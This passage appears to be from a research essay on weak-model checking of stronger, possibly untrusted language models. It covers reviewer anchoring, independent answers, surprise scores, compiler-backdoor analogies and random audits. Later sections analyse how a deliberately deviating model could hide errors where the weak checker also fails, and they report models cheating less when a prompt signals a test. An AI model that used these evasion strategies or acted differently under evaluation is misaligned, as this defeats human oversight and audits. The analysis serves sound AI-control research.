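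Letting the weaker model write the final answer also made results clearly worse than the stronger model's own answers in 22 of the 48 pairs. Results were better in 8 pairs and not clearly different in 18. Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on code by 12 points. Accuracy fell more often when the capability gap was large, in 10 of the 13 pairs at least 14 points apart compared with 12 of the 35 closer pairs. An operator who uses reviews only to choose what to audit avoids this loss of accuracy but still misses the errors that the reviewer has come to share.

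Stronger reviewers also followed weaker models, though less often. When only the stronger reviewer had the right answer, it kept that answer 40% of the time. Qwen3-8B reviewing Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics scored 33.2 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B alone, but Qwen3-8B working alone would have scored another 6.4 points higher.

Zhang and Shrestha had some of the models review their own earlier answers to test whether going over a question a second time was enough to make them drop right answers. The models kept 99.8% of the right answers that the other model had missed in mathematics and 91% in general knowledge, compared with 65% and 44% when they read the other model's answer. In an earlier run on 1,000 mathematics questions, Ministral-8B was right on 22 that the much stronger Qwen3-8B missed. It kept all 22 right answers when it reviewed its own work and none when it reviewed Qwen3-8B's,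 and in 20 cases it switched to Qwen3-8B's wrong answer. Models may have some preference for their own writing, but that would still be a form of following whatever answer they read.

### Attempts to keep a reviewer independent

Telling reviewers to solve the question before looking at the other solution did not help them keep their right answers when Zhang and Shrestha tried it on four combinations of models. The reviewers kept 55% of the right answers that only they had, compared with 61% under the ordinary instructions.

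The problem was that the prompt already contained the other model's solution. Reviewers often committed to a different answer from the one they gave alone, and 270 of those 479 changed answers matched the other model's. Once a reviewer committed to a right answer, it kept that answer in 143 of 144 cases. Reviewers often skipped the step in mathematics, so mathematics wasn't a completely fair test of the instruction.

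They also tried a third call, in which the reviewer read its own earlier answer and the other model's side by side, without labels. This recovered many right answers, but it also led reviewers to return to their own mistakes. On questions that exactly one of the two models had got right, the weaker models were right 58% to 62% of the time, depending on which answer came first, compared with 71% after an ordinary review and 73% for the stronger model alone.

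Longer reasoning helped more. Without its "thinking" mode, Qwen3-8B was right and Qwen3-32B wrong on 23 questions, and Qwen3-8B kept its right answer on only 3 of them. With thinking on, there were 64 such questions, and it kept its answer on 43. On 14 of the other 21, it switched to Qwen3-32B's answer. But thinking also raised Qwen3-8B's own accuracy to 96%, well above that of Qwen3-32B, which ran without thinking. So this is evidence about a reviewer stronger than the model it checks, and it doesn't show that thinking would protect a weaker one.

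The reliable method is to ask the weak model in a separate call and store its answer before it sees anything from the strong model. This takes no more compute than a review. By Zhang and Shrestha's measure (model size multiplied by the amount of text read and written), two separate answers take 1.9 times as much compute as the stronger model alone, and a review by the weaker model takes 2.6 times as much, because the reviewer has to read a whole solution. If written text counts four times as much as text read, the two take about the same amount. An operator can still ask for a review afterwards, as long as it doesn't replace the stored answer.

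### Choosing between two independent answers

For each pair, Zhang and Shrestha also trained a small statistical model, the selector, to choose between the two stored answers. They trained it on questions with known answers. The selector estimates how likely each answer is to be right from features such as its length, the probabilities the answering model gave to its own words, and whether the two answers agree.

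The selector was 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone and 2.7 points more accurate than a review by the weaker model. It was not significantly worse than either in any pair, but it recovered only about 15% of the headroom. JEV, a commercial judging model that read the question and both answers, gained 4.1 points.

The selector's training was essential. An untrained rule, which took the answer from whichever model had given its own words the higher probability, was 3.7 points worse than always using the stronger model. For monitoring, an operator doesn't need to choose between the two answers, but estimates like the selector's could help decide which disagreements to audit first.

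### Two reviewers with the same score

Reviewers can be equally accurate alone and still differ greatly in how useful their reviews are. *Who Should Verify?* gives an example with newer models. Haiku-5-5 got 786 of 1,000 questions right. Two other models, which had each scored 803 alone, then reviewed its answers.

| Reviewer | Right alone | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
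|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4-5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini each corrected a little under half of Haiku-5-5's 214 errors, a far higher rate than the weak open models achieved. But Haiku-4-5 also changed nearly twice as many right answers to wrong ones as GPT-5.4-mini did. Someone auditing every change would have found almost the same number of errors with either reviewer, but many more false alarms with Haiku-4-5. Both reviewers were slightly more accurate than the model they checked, so this is not a case of a weaker model checking a stronger one.

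Operators should therefore judge reviewers by auditing their reviews. Over four such comparisons, this led to answers 2.9 points more accurate than picking reviewers by their scores alone. The auditor needed correct answers for only about 223 of 700 questions to find a choice within one percentage point of the best, because questions on which all the candidates agree can't change their ranking.

Those unchecked agreements can hide many errors. In another test, a model wrote 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore, and the choice was whether to rely on the figure quoted in each report or the result of the model's latest calculation. The two differed in only five reports, and checking those five was enough to show that they were right equally often across all 48. Recomputing all 48 figures showed that each source was right only eight times, so the two agreed on a wrong figure in at least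 35 reports.

### Why a strong model's errors are hard to recognise

In the experiments described above, the reviewer gave its own answer. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the reviewer only reasoned about a solution and then called it correct or incorrect. GPT-4o and 14 open models judged one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

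Reviewers rejected wrong solutions less often when stronger models had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. The comparison covers only problems on which every model produced at least one wrong solution, so the difference isn't just because strong models fail on harder problems.

Zhou and colleagues looked at the solutions to find out why. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other errors that are visible on the surface. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so its solution is consistent but its answer is wrong. When another model searched the solutions for surface errors, it found fewer in those written by stronger models.

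Reviewers also did much of their checking by solving the problem themselves and comparing results. On hard problems they wrongly rejected more correct solutions, and 39% of those rejections contained a mistake in the reviewer's own solution. This weakens the argument that a weak model can check work it could not have produced. On the hardest problems, more capable reviewers were hardly better than weaker ones.

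GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a reviewer also shrank as the models writing the solutions got stronger, because neither reviewer helped strong models much. Discarding the solutions a reviewer rejected raised a strong model's accuracy by at most about 10 points.

A reviewer that rejects only 17% of wrong solutions could still be useful if it seldom rejects right ones. Suppose the strong model gets 200 of 10,000 questions wrong, and the reviewer catches 34 of those errors. If it also rejects 2% of the right answers, the auditor has 230 rejections to check, and about one in seven is a real error. A random sample of 230 answers would contain about five errors. But if the reviewer rejects 10% of the right answers, the auditor has more than 1,000 rejections to check, and only about one in thirty is a real error. In most combinations that Zhou and colleagues tested, reviewers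 accepted over 70% of the right solutions, and they accepted nearly all of those written by the strongest models. Reviews may therefore give an auditor a short list with a fairly high share of real errors, but the list will omit most of the errors.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Three small commercial models served as readers, judging each answer first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the average accuracy of the second judgement over four groups: right answers and wrong answers, each split by whether the first judgement was correct. All four groups count equally, so a reader who accepts every answer scores 50%.

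Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five sets of questions. The most accurate models, which included Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, tended to have among the lowest scores, mainly because of how they did on their wrong answers. Each set had only 200 questions, so a model that is right 95% of the time gives ten wrong answers to judge, which makes individual results unreliable. The models were also wrong on different questions, a difference that Zhou and colleagues had controlled for. This difference hardly matters to an operator, who needs to catch the errors a strong model makes on hard questions.

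Training may be part of the cause. Zhu and colleagues tested Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B at successive stages of their training. In a test on school mathematics problems, readers caught 72% of the wrong answers they had first accepted from Tulu3.1-8B once they saw its explanations. That share fell to 60% after a later stage, in which the model learned from examples of which responses people prefer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this stage makes every explanation more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

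The explanations didn't help people either. Nineteen students judged answers to competition problems correctly 84% of the time without an explanation and 81% of the time with one, a difference too small to mean much in a group that size.

Rewriting the explanations in a clearer style gave no consistent improvement. In mathematics, it helped to compare a solution with several other attempts at the same problem and point out where they diverged. The other attempts provided the clue to the error, as an independent answer does. A weak model that never reads the strong model's solution can't be misled by how coherent that solution seems.

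### Measuring a second model's surprise

A checker doesn't have to write anything. To measure how unlikely an answer seems to a second model, Gorbett and Jana use the probability that this model gives to each successive token, a word or part of a word. If the answer has T tokens and the checker gives them the probabilities p₁ to p_T, the surprise score is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T)

For a one-token answer, this is 1/p. An answer to which the checker assigned a probability of 50% scores 2, and one to which it assigned 1% scores 100.

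Researchers usually grade such a score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would have an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a score that ranks every wrong answer above every right one would have an AUROC of 1.

On MMLU, the surprise score had an average AUROC of 0.73 across 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The advantage was smaller on school mathematics (0.62 against 0.58). On trivia questions without a text to consult, the first model's own uncertainty did slightly better (0.78 against 0.75).

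A plain comparison of two answers can also be graded by AUROC. Because it gives only two scores, "same" and "different", its AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it does not flag. In the earlier example with error rates of 20% and 2%, independent errors would give an AUROC of 0.80. With the larger overlap, the comparison flags 25% of the strong model's wrong answers and does not flag 81% of its right ones, for an AUROC of 0.53.

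Gorbett and Jana tested this too, on pairs of models whose accuracies differed by more than five points. Comparing answers did about as well as the surprise score on multiple-choice questions (0.76 against 0.75) and far better on school mathematics (0.90 against 0.62). Two models rarely arrive at the same wrong number, so matching numbers are good evidence that both are right.

The low surprise score in mathematics may be another form of anchoring. The checker reads the first model's working before the result, and after a page of plausible steps, the result is no longer surprising. Scoring only the final number made little difference, which fits this explanation. The surprise score takes less compute, since the checker reads an answer instead of writing one. But where answers are short and exact, having the checker write its own seems well worth the extra compute.

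These results may not apply to weak checkers, because in every pair the checker was at least as accurate as the model it checked. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that they did not directly test the reverse. In the four pairs where the models' accuracy was within about one point, the checked model's own uncertainty outperformed the surprise score, which in one pair did worse than chance, at 0.42. Among the other pairs, the size of the checker's lead made no clear difference on MMLU, so using varied models may matter more than using a strong checker. But the checker was ahead in all of those pairs, and the pattern may not hold when it is behind.

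### Other tests with weak checkers

Few other studies have a weaker model check a stronger one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes fairly close and uses longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and several models looked for the errors. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude at reviewing the same material.

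One review by Claude and one by a model from another company together found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by Claude. However, this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, found, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Planted errors may also be easier to find than a strong model's own mistakes, which tend to fit in with everything around them.

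*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) studies reviewers that can send work back for revision. It finds that a more capable reviewer is better at choosing which answers to reject but no better at repairing them. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, to reduce how much they had to read. This truncation changed what the weak reviewer wrote, so its results may not hold for complete solutions.

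In some research, a check is "weak" because it is less reliable than a second check, not because the checker is less capable than the model it checks. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), for example, DeepSeek-Chat scored GPT-4o-mini's mathematics solutions from 0 to 1, and the scores helped determine when to call a more reliable check against the answer key. This resembles an operator deciding what to audit.

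Tests like these also get harder to run as models improve. When Zhang and Shrestha turned on thinking for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each model got 96% to 98% of 500 mathematics questions right. Across the six pairings of reviewer and reviewed model, there were only 48 cases in which the reviewer alone had been right, and the reviewer kept its correct answer in 24 of them. That is too few cases to measure how much a checker adds, so researchers will need harder questions with reliable answer keys.

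## When the strong model chooses where to deviate

The mistakes measured so far were all unintended. Operators call the strong model untrusted because it might also make mistakes on purpose, and those need not occur on the questions that are hardest for it.

In Littlewood and Miller's formula, the joint error rate is w × s plus the covariance of the two models' difficulty functions, θweak and θstrong. When errors are accidental, the covariance depends on which questions are difficult for each model, so someone with an answer key can measure it and expect a similar value on similar questions. But a strong model that deviates on purpose can give wrong answers to questions that are easy for it. It therefore partly determines θstrong and can choose the covariance, within the limits of the information it has about the weak model.

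### The hard questions again

In the earlier example, one question in ten is hard, and the weak model's error rate is 92% on the hard questions and 12% on the others. Suppose the strong model could answer every question correctly but deliberately gives 200 wrong answers in 10,000. In the table's second column, it puts them all on hard questions without knowing which of those the weak model will miss. In the third, it knows exactly which questions the weak model will miss.

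| | Accidental errors | All on hard questions | All where the weak model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model wrong | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Both wrong | 112 | 184 | 200 |
| Exposed errors | 88 | 16 | 0 |
| Answers differ | 1,976 | 1,832 | 1,800 |
| Strong model wrong when answers differ | 4.5% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Strong model wrong when answers agree | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |

Moving the errors to hard questions doubles the covariance, from 0.72 to 1.44 percentage points. The exposed share drops from 44% to 8%, although neither model's accuracy changes. An auditor who checked all 1,832 disagreements would find 16 errors, while the same number of random checks would find about 37.

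The disagreement rate falls from 19.8% to 18.3%, which in principle is a clue. A strong model that made no mistakes would disagree with the weak one on exactly the 20% of questions the weak one gets wrong. A rate below 20% is possible only if the strong model shares more than half of its errors with the weak one. The bounds derived earlier imply that the strong model is wrong on at least 1.7% of questions, close to the true 2%.

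To use this clue, the operator has to know the weak model's error rate on these particular questions. If only 8% of them were hard instead of 10%, two models making ordinary mistakes would also disagree about 18.4% of the time. An operator who sees disagreements become rarer is also more likely to feel reassured than to investigate.

A smaller number of deliberate errors would be even less visible. Suppose the strong model makes its usual 200 accidental errors and adds 20 deliberate ones, on hard questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. The disagreement rate falls by less than 0.2 points, well within chance variation. The comparison still exposes about 90 of the 220 errors, so its overall detection rate is almost unchanged at 41%, but it exposes only 8% of the deliberate errors.

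There is an 81% chance that at least one of the 20 deliberate errors causes a disagreement. The auditor who checks that disagreement will find a wrong answer to a hard question, much like the accidental errors, so it is easier to expose a deliberate error than to recognise that it was deliberate.

### What the strong model would have to know

The drop to 8% assumes that the strong model can tell hard questions from ordinary ones without fail. If a share h of its deviations falls on hard questions, the comparison exposes

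0.88 − 0.80h

of them. Deviations scattered at random have an h of 10%, and the comparison exposes 80% of them. If one in five of the questions that the strong model takes for hard is really an ordinary one, the exposed share is 24%. To get below 8%, the strong model would have to know which individual questions the weak model gets wrong.

Recognising a difficult question is probably easier than predicting which models will get it wrong. In the Knight–Leveson data, program 20 failed on every input where program 8 did, but on only two of the 71 where program 7 did. Knowing that an input was difficult would not have been enough to predict this. A strong model may have learned a lot about an older model that many people have used and written about. But the studies of shared mistakes measured only how often errors coincide, so they don't show how well one model can predict another's errors.

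Randomness also protects the operator, because many models answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If the weak model gets a question wrong 60% of the time, a strong model that deviates on that question has a 40% chance of being exposed, even if it can predict that error rate exactly.

To go undetected, the strong model must also give the same wrong answer as the weak model. If both are wrong on a question with two options, their answers always match, but with more options they may differ. When two models on the Helm leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. At that rate, the comparison would expose 45% of the deviations on hard questions instead of 8%. It would expose fewer if the strong model could guess the weak model's likely mistake.

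A deliberate deviation presumably has some purpose. A weak model might make the same calculation error as the strong model, but it is unlikely to accidentally write the same hidden flaw that lets an outsider into a company's network. When both models answer independently, a deviation stays hidden only if it looks like one of the weak model's ordinary mistakes, which rules out many of the most harmful outputs. This is probably the best argument for having the models answer independently when the strong model may deviate on purpose.

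It applies less to reviews, where the weak model only has to accept the output. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a reviewer rejected just 17% of Qwen3-32B's wrong mathematics solutions, even though the errors were accidental and nobody had tried to disguise them.

### Deliberate faults in computer security

Computer security has long had to deal with deliberate faults, and some specialists doubt that probability applies to attacks at all, because attackers know what they are doing. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that "deliberate" describes how a failure comes about, not the sequence of failures the system's owner sees. The owner doesn't know when the next successful attack will come, and the attacker doesn't know everything about the system. Probability can express both kinds of uncertainty if it means strength of belief rather than frequency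 in repeated trials.

The probability of an attack is hard to estimate. Large numbers of vandals leave enough data for forecasts, but statistics are almost no help in predicting a single attack by a hostile government. A language model that deviates on purpose might act many times, as vandals do, yet leave no earlier record from which to estimate how often.

Littlewood and Strigini apply the same formula to two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer system for signs of an attack. Here θ is the probability that a detector misses a particular attack. The average miss rates and the covariance depend on how often each attack occurs. Attackers control that frequency, so they can make both detectors miss more often without changing the detectors.

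In practice nobody can know the θ functions for every possible attack, so Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately on each type of attack. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of one type and 60% of another, and their misses are independent within each type. If they are weak against the same type, together they miss 36% of that type and 1% of the other. An attacker who knows this will use only the type they miss more often. If they are weak against different types, together they miss 6% of each type, and the attacker gains nothing by choosing one type over the other.

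Littlewood and Strigini call this tailored diversity, meaning that each defence should be strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. For an operator, the weak model's average accuracy therefore matters less than its accuracy on its worst kind of question. In the example, the weak model's error rate is 20% on average but 92% on hard questions.

An operator who can recognise hard questions could therefore audit the ones on which the models agree. If the strong model deviates only on hard questions, the models agree on 248 of them and are wrong on 184 of those. The strong model might respond by deviating on ordinary questions instead, but there the comparison exposes 88% of its errors. The audits would be useful even if they found no errors, because they would push the strong model to deviate on questions where the weak model is a good checker.

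*Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks* (Popov, 2017) extends the reliability models by assuming that a successful attack adds failure regions to a program, meaning sets of inputs on which it newly fails. Popov models a protection system with two diverse programs, either of which can act alone, under attacks that range from independent to synchronised. Synchronised attacks can make the system more than ten times less reliable than independent ones.

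Coordination can make joint failures much more common. Suppose attackers make each of two programs fail on 1% of inputs. Both programs fail on about one input in 10,000 if the attackers choose the inputs for each program independently, but on one in 100 if they choose the same inputs for both. Attackers have to break into both of Popov's programs to make the failures coincide. A strong language model would need no access to the weak one, because the weak model already fails on some inputs and the strong model only has to find them.

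### Diverse double-compiling

Comparison with a second, trusted program is very good at exposing one kind of deliberate tampering, an attack on a compiler. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door when it compiles the login program of an operating system. It also detects when it is compiling its own source code, and then it puts both tricks into the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source code. People who read the source will find nothing wrong, and compiling it again won't remove the attack.

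Thompson tried his malicious compiler on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. Ordinary back-to-back testing would be unlikely to catch such a compiler, because it behaves correctly on almost every program. Random tests like Csmith's would almost certainly miss it.

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) develops a better comparison that Henry Spencer proposed in 1998. Here A is the suspect compiler, T is the trusted one, and S is the source code that supposedly produced A.

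1. Compile S with A. If the result isn't identical to A, the compiler can't reproduce itself, and the test has to wait until someone finds out why.
2. Compile S with T, which produces a new compiler, X. Its file differs from A's because T translates programs in its own way, but if S really is A's source code, X should behave just as A does.
3. Compile S with X. Since X should do the same thing as A, the result should be identical to A, bit for bit.

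If the files differ, either A contains something that S does not, or one of the test's assumptions is false. A can't interfere with the second and third steps, because neither step runs A.

A malicious compiler survives recompilation only if it deviates when it compiles its own source code, so the tester knows in advance one input on which it must deviate and doesn't have to guess which programs trigger the attack. Comparing the complete files also covers every hidden behavior at once, including any triggered only by programs the tester has never heard of.

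T can be a very poor compiler in most respects. It can be slow, produce slow programs and run on a different kind of computer. Wheeler suggests writing a new one, since it only has to compile a single program. But it must translate that program correctly. A mistake would probably cause a mismatch, because it could hide an attack only by reproducing A's secret code exactly. T's accidental errors therefore tend to cause false alarms, unlike those of a weak language model, which can hide the strong model's deviation.

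Wheeler got false alarms when he tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with the widely used compiler gcc as T. The files didn't match at first, and after much effort he traced the differences to two harmless faults in tcc. One made it choose longer instructions than necessary, and the other left two bytes of a stored number unset. Once he corrected both, the files were identical.

This tested only whether a clean compiler can pass. Wheeler had good reason to believe that his copy of tcc was clean, and he had originally built it with gcc. The 2005 paper's only evidence that the method catches an attack is its argument. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, adds a formal proof and demonstrations on gcc and on two versions of a small Lisp compiler, one of them deliberately corrupted. The method detected the corrupted version.

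A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. If the source is malicious, the compiler will be too, but people can find the malicious part by reading the source.

### Which of these conditions language models meet

The method needs one exact correct output, a process that anyone can reproduce, and a trusted compiler that is not subverted in the same way as the suspect one.

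Open-ended outputs fail the first condition. Two good legal memos on the same question will differ in nearly every sentence, so a comparison has to tolerate differences, and the strong model can hide a deviation among them. Wheeler considers inexact comparison for compilers too, for instance when files contain the time of compilation. He warns that proving the remaining differences harmless is "extremely difficult" when there is an adversary. Compilers need inexact comparison only occasionally, but every useful comparison of long texts is inexact.

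Short answers, such as numbers and multiple-choice options, allow an exact comparison, but the weak model is often wrong. The closest parallel to T would be a checker that is slow and limited but right about one narrow task, such as an ordinary program that adds up an invoice.

Reproducibility is also less useful for language models. An operator can often make a model give the same output for the same prompt by removing randomness, but this doesn't make the weak model write what an honest strong model would have written. Wheeler's method works despite the differences between compilers because T can build X, a working equivalent of A, from the source code. A weak language model has no source code it could use to build an honest equivalent of the strong one.

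The third condition is the easiest to meet. Wheeler points out that a compiler written long before A is unlikely to contain a trigger designed for A. Similarly, a weak model trained before the strong model existed is unlikely to have learned to cover for it. Just as A should ideally never have compiled T, the weak model should not have learned from the strong model's outputs. Testers should also make sure that a supposedly old copy is in fact old.

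The compiler T does not have to be honest in every respect, as long as it does nothing to distort this test. Similarly, the operator only needs to trust that a weak model won't help hide the strong model's deviations. But meeting this condition achieves less for language models than for compilers, because the weak model's unintentional mistakes can be enough to hide those deviations.

### Random audits of agreed answers

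When the strong model chooses where to deviate, its deviations tend to be among the answers on which the two models agree, so an operator who audits only disagreements will miss most of them. Checking a random sample of the agreed answers catches some of these, because the strong model can't predict a properly random draw, even though it can predict which questions are hard for the weak model.

If an operator audits each item with probability a, and the audit always finds the truth, the chance of catching at least one of k deviations is

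1 − (1 − a)^k

With 200 deviations and an audit rate of 1%, the chance of catching at least one is 87%. This chance doesn't depend on where the deviations are or how many the weak model would have missed. In the example, 184 of the 200 deviations are on agreed questions, so auditing 1% of the agreed questions, about 82, has an 84% chance of catching at least one.

| Deviations | 1% audited | 5% audited | 20% audited |
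|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |

The table also shows that a deviating model could still escape random audits by deviating rarely. A single wrong output could do enough damage, and auditing 1% of outputs will almost certainly miss it. As with other rare failures, only a very large number of audits would help. Random audits therefore work best against harm that builds up over many outputs.

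Catching one deviation also doesn't prevent the rest. A 1% audit finds about two of 200 deviations and misses the others. Even two could be enough warning if the operator then withdraws the model or checks all its earlier work.

The warning may not be clear, however, because the audit would be just as likely to find at least one error if the strong model had made 200 by accident. In the example, 1.4% of agreed answers are wrong if the errors are accidental and 2.3% are wrong if the strong model has moved them all to hard questions. Reliably telling these rates apart would take well over a thousand audits. A single wrong multiple-choice answer wouldn't justify an investigation, but a hidden back door in a program would, because its purpose is clear.

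The operator can also use the sample to estimate the joint error rate c, which can't be determined from the comparison alone. If 300 randomly chosen agreed answers are all correct, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all agreed answers are wrong, though that could still mean nearly 80 errors among the roughly 8,000 agreements in the example.

All this assumes that the auditor judges every sampled answer correctly. If the auditor recognises only half of the deviations in the sample, the 87% falls to 63%. It will fall further if deviations are concentrated on hard questions, which are likely to be hard for auditors too. An auditor who relies on the weak model for help would lose much of the benefit of auditing, because the audit would then tend to miss the same errors as the comparison.

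### Do rates measured in tests carry over to use?

Engineers usually judge a checker by its coverage, the share of failures it catches. Popov and Strigini (2010) discuss how to assess asymmetric systems, in which one component performs the task and a different kind of component monitors the first. They note that engineers estimate coverage from records of use or by planting faults, and that these methods have received less scrutiny than the assumption that two similar programs fail independently.

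Suppose an operator tests a strong model that might deviate on purpose and finds that the weak model exposes 44% of the strong model's known errors. If those errors were all accidental, the 44% applies only to accidental errors. The weak model might expose only 8% of deliberate ones, and the operator couldn't tell this from the test.

A model could behave this way only if it can tell tests from real use, or at least suspects when it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs. This doesn't show that the model acted on the possibility, and the evidence on what models do when they suspect a test is mixed.

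Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in actual use, whereas models that behave well only when someone is checking would be expected to do better in tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. These tests may therefore partly measure how well a model guesses what the tester wants.

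A newer model gave a different result. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Peralice describes the findings as very tentative, and this is a single obvious test, but it shows that a model's measured rate of misbehaviour can depend heavily on one sentence in the prompt.

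Developers have measured how often models notice tests more thoroughly than they have measured how noticing changes the models' behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts. According to cheema, the report gives almost no estimate of how the model would have acted without that awareness, or whether it would have acted better or worse.

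More realistic tests should help. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and seeing how a new model would respond. The test questions are then more likely to resemble those in use, and the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. Random audits of live outputs go further because they directly measure the strong model's errors in use.

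Because the weak model is trusted, its operator has no reason to think it deliberately performs better in tests than in real use. Its error rate on each kind of question should be about the same in use as in a test with similar questions. From those rates alone, the operator in the example could calculate that the exposed share might fall to 8% if the strong model can recognise hard questions, and to zero if it can predict the weak model's individual mistakes. The 44% is less likely to carry over because it depends on which questions the strong model gets wrong, and its deliberate errors may fall on different questions from its recorded accidental ones.
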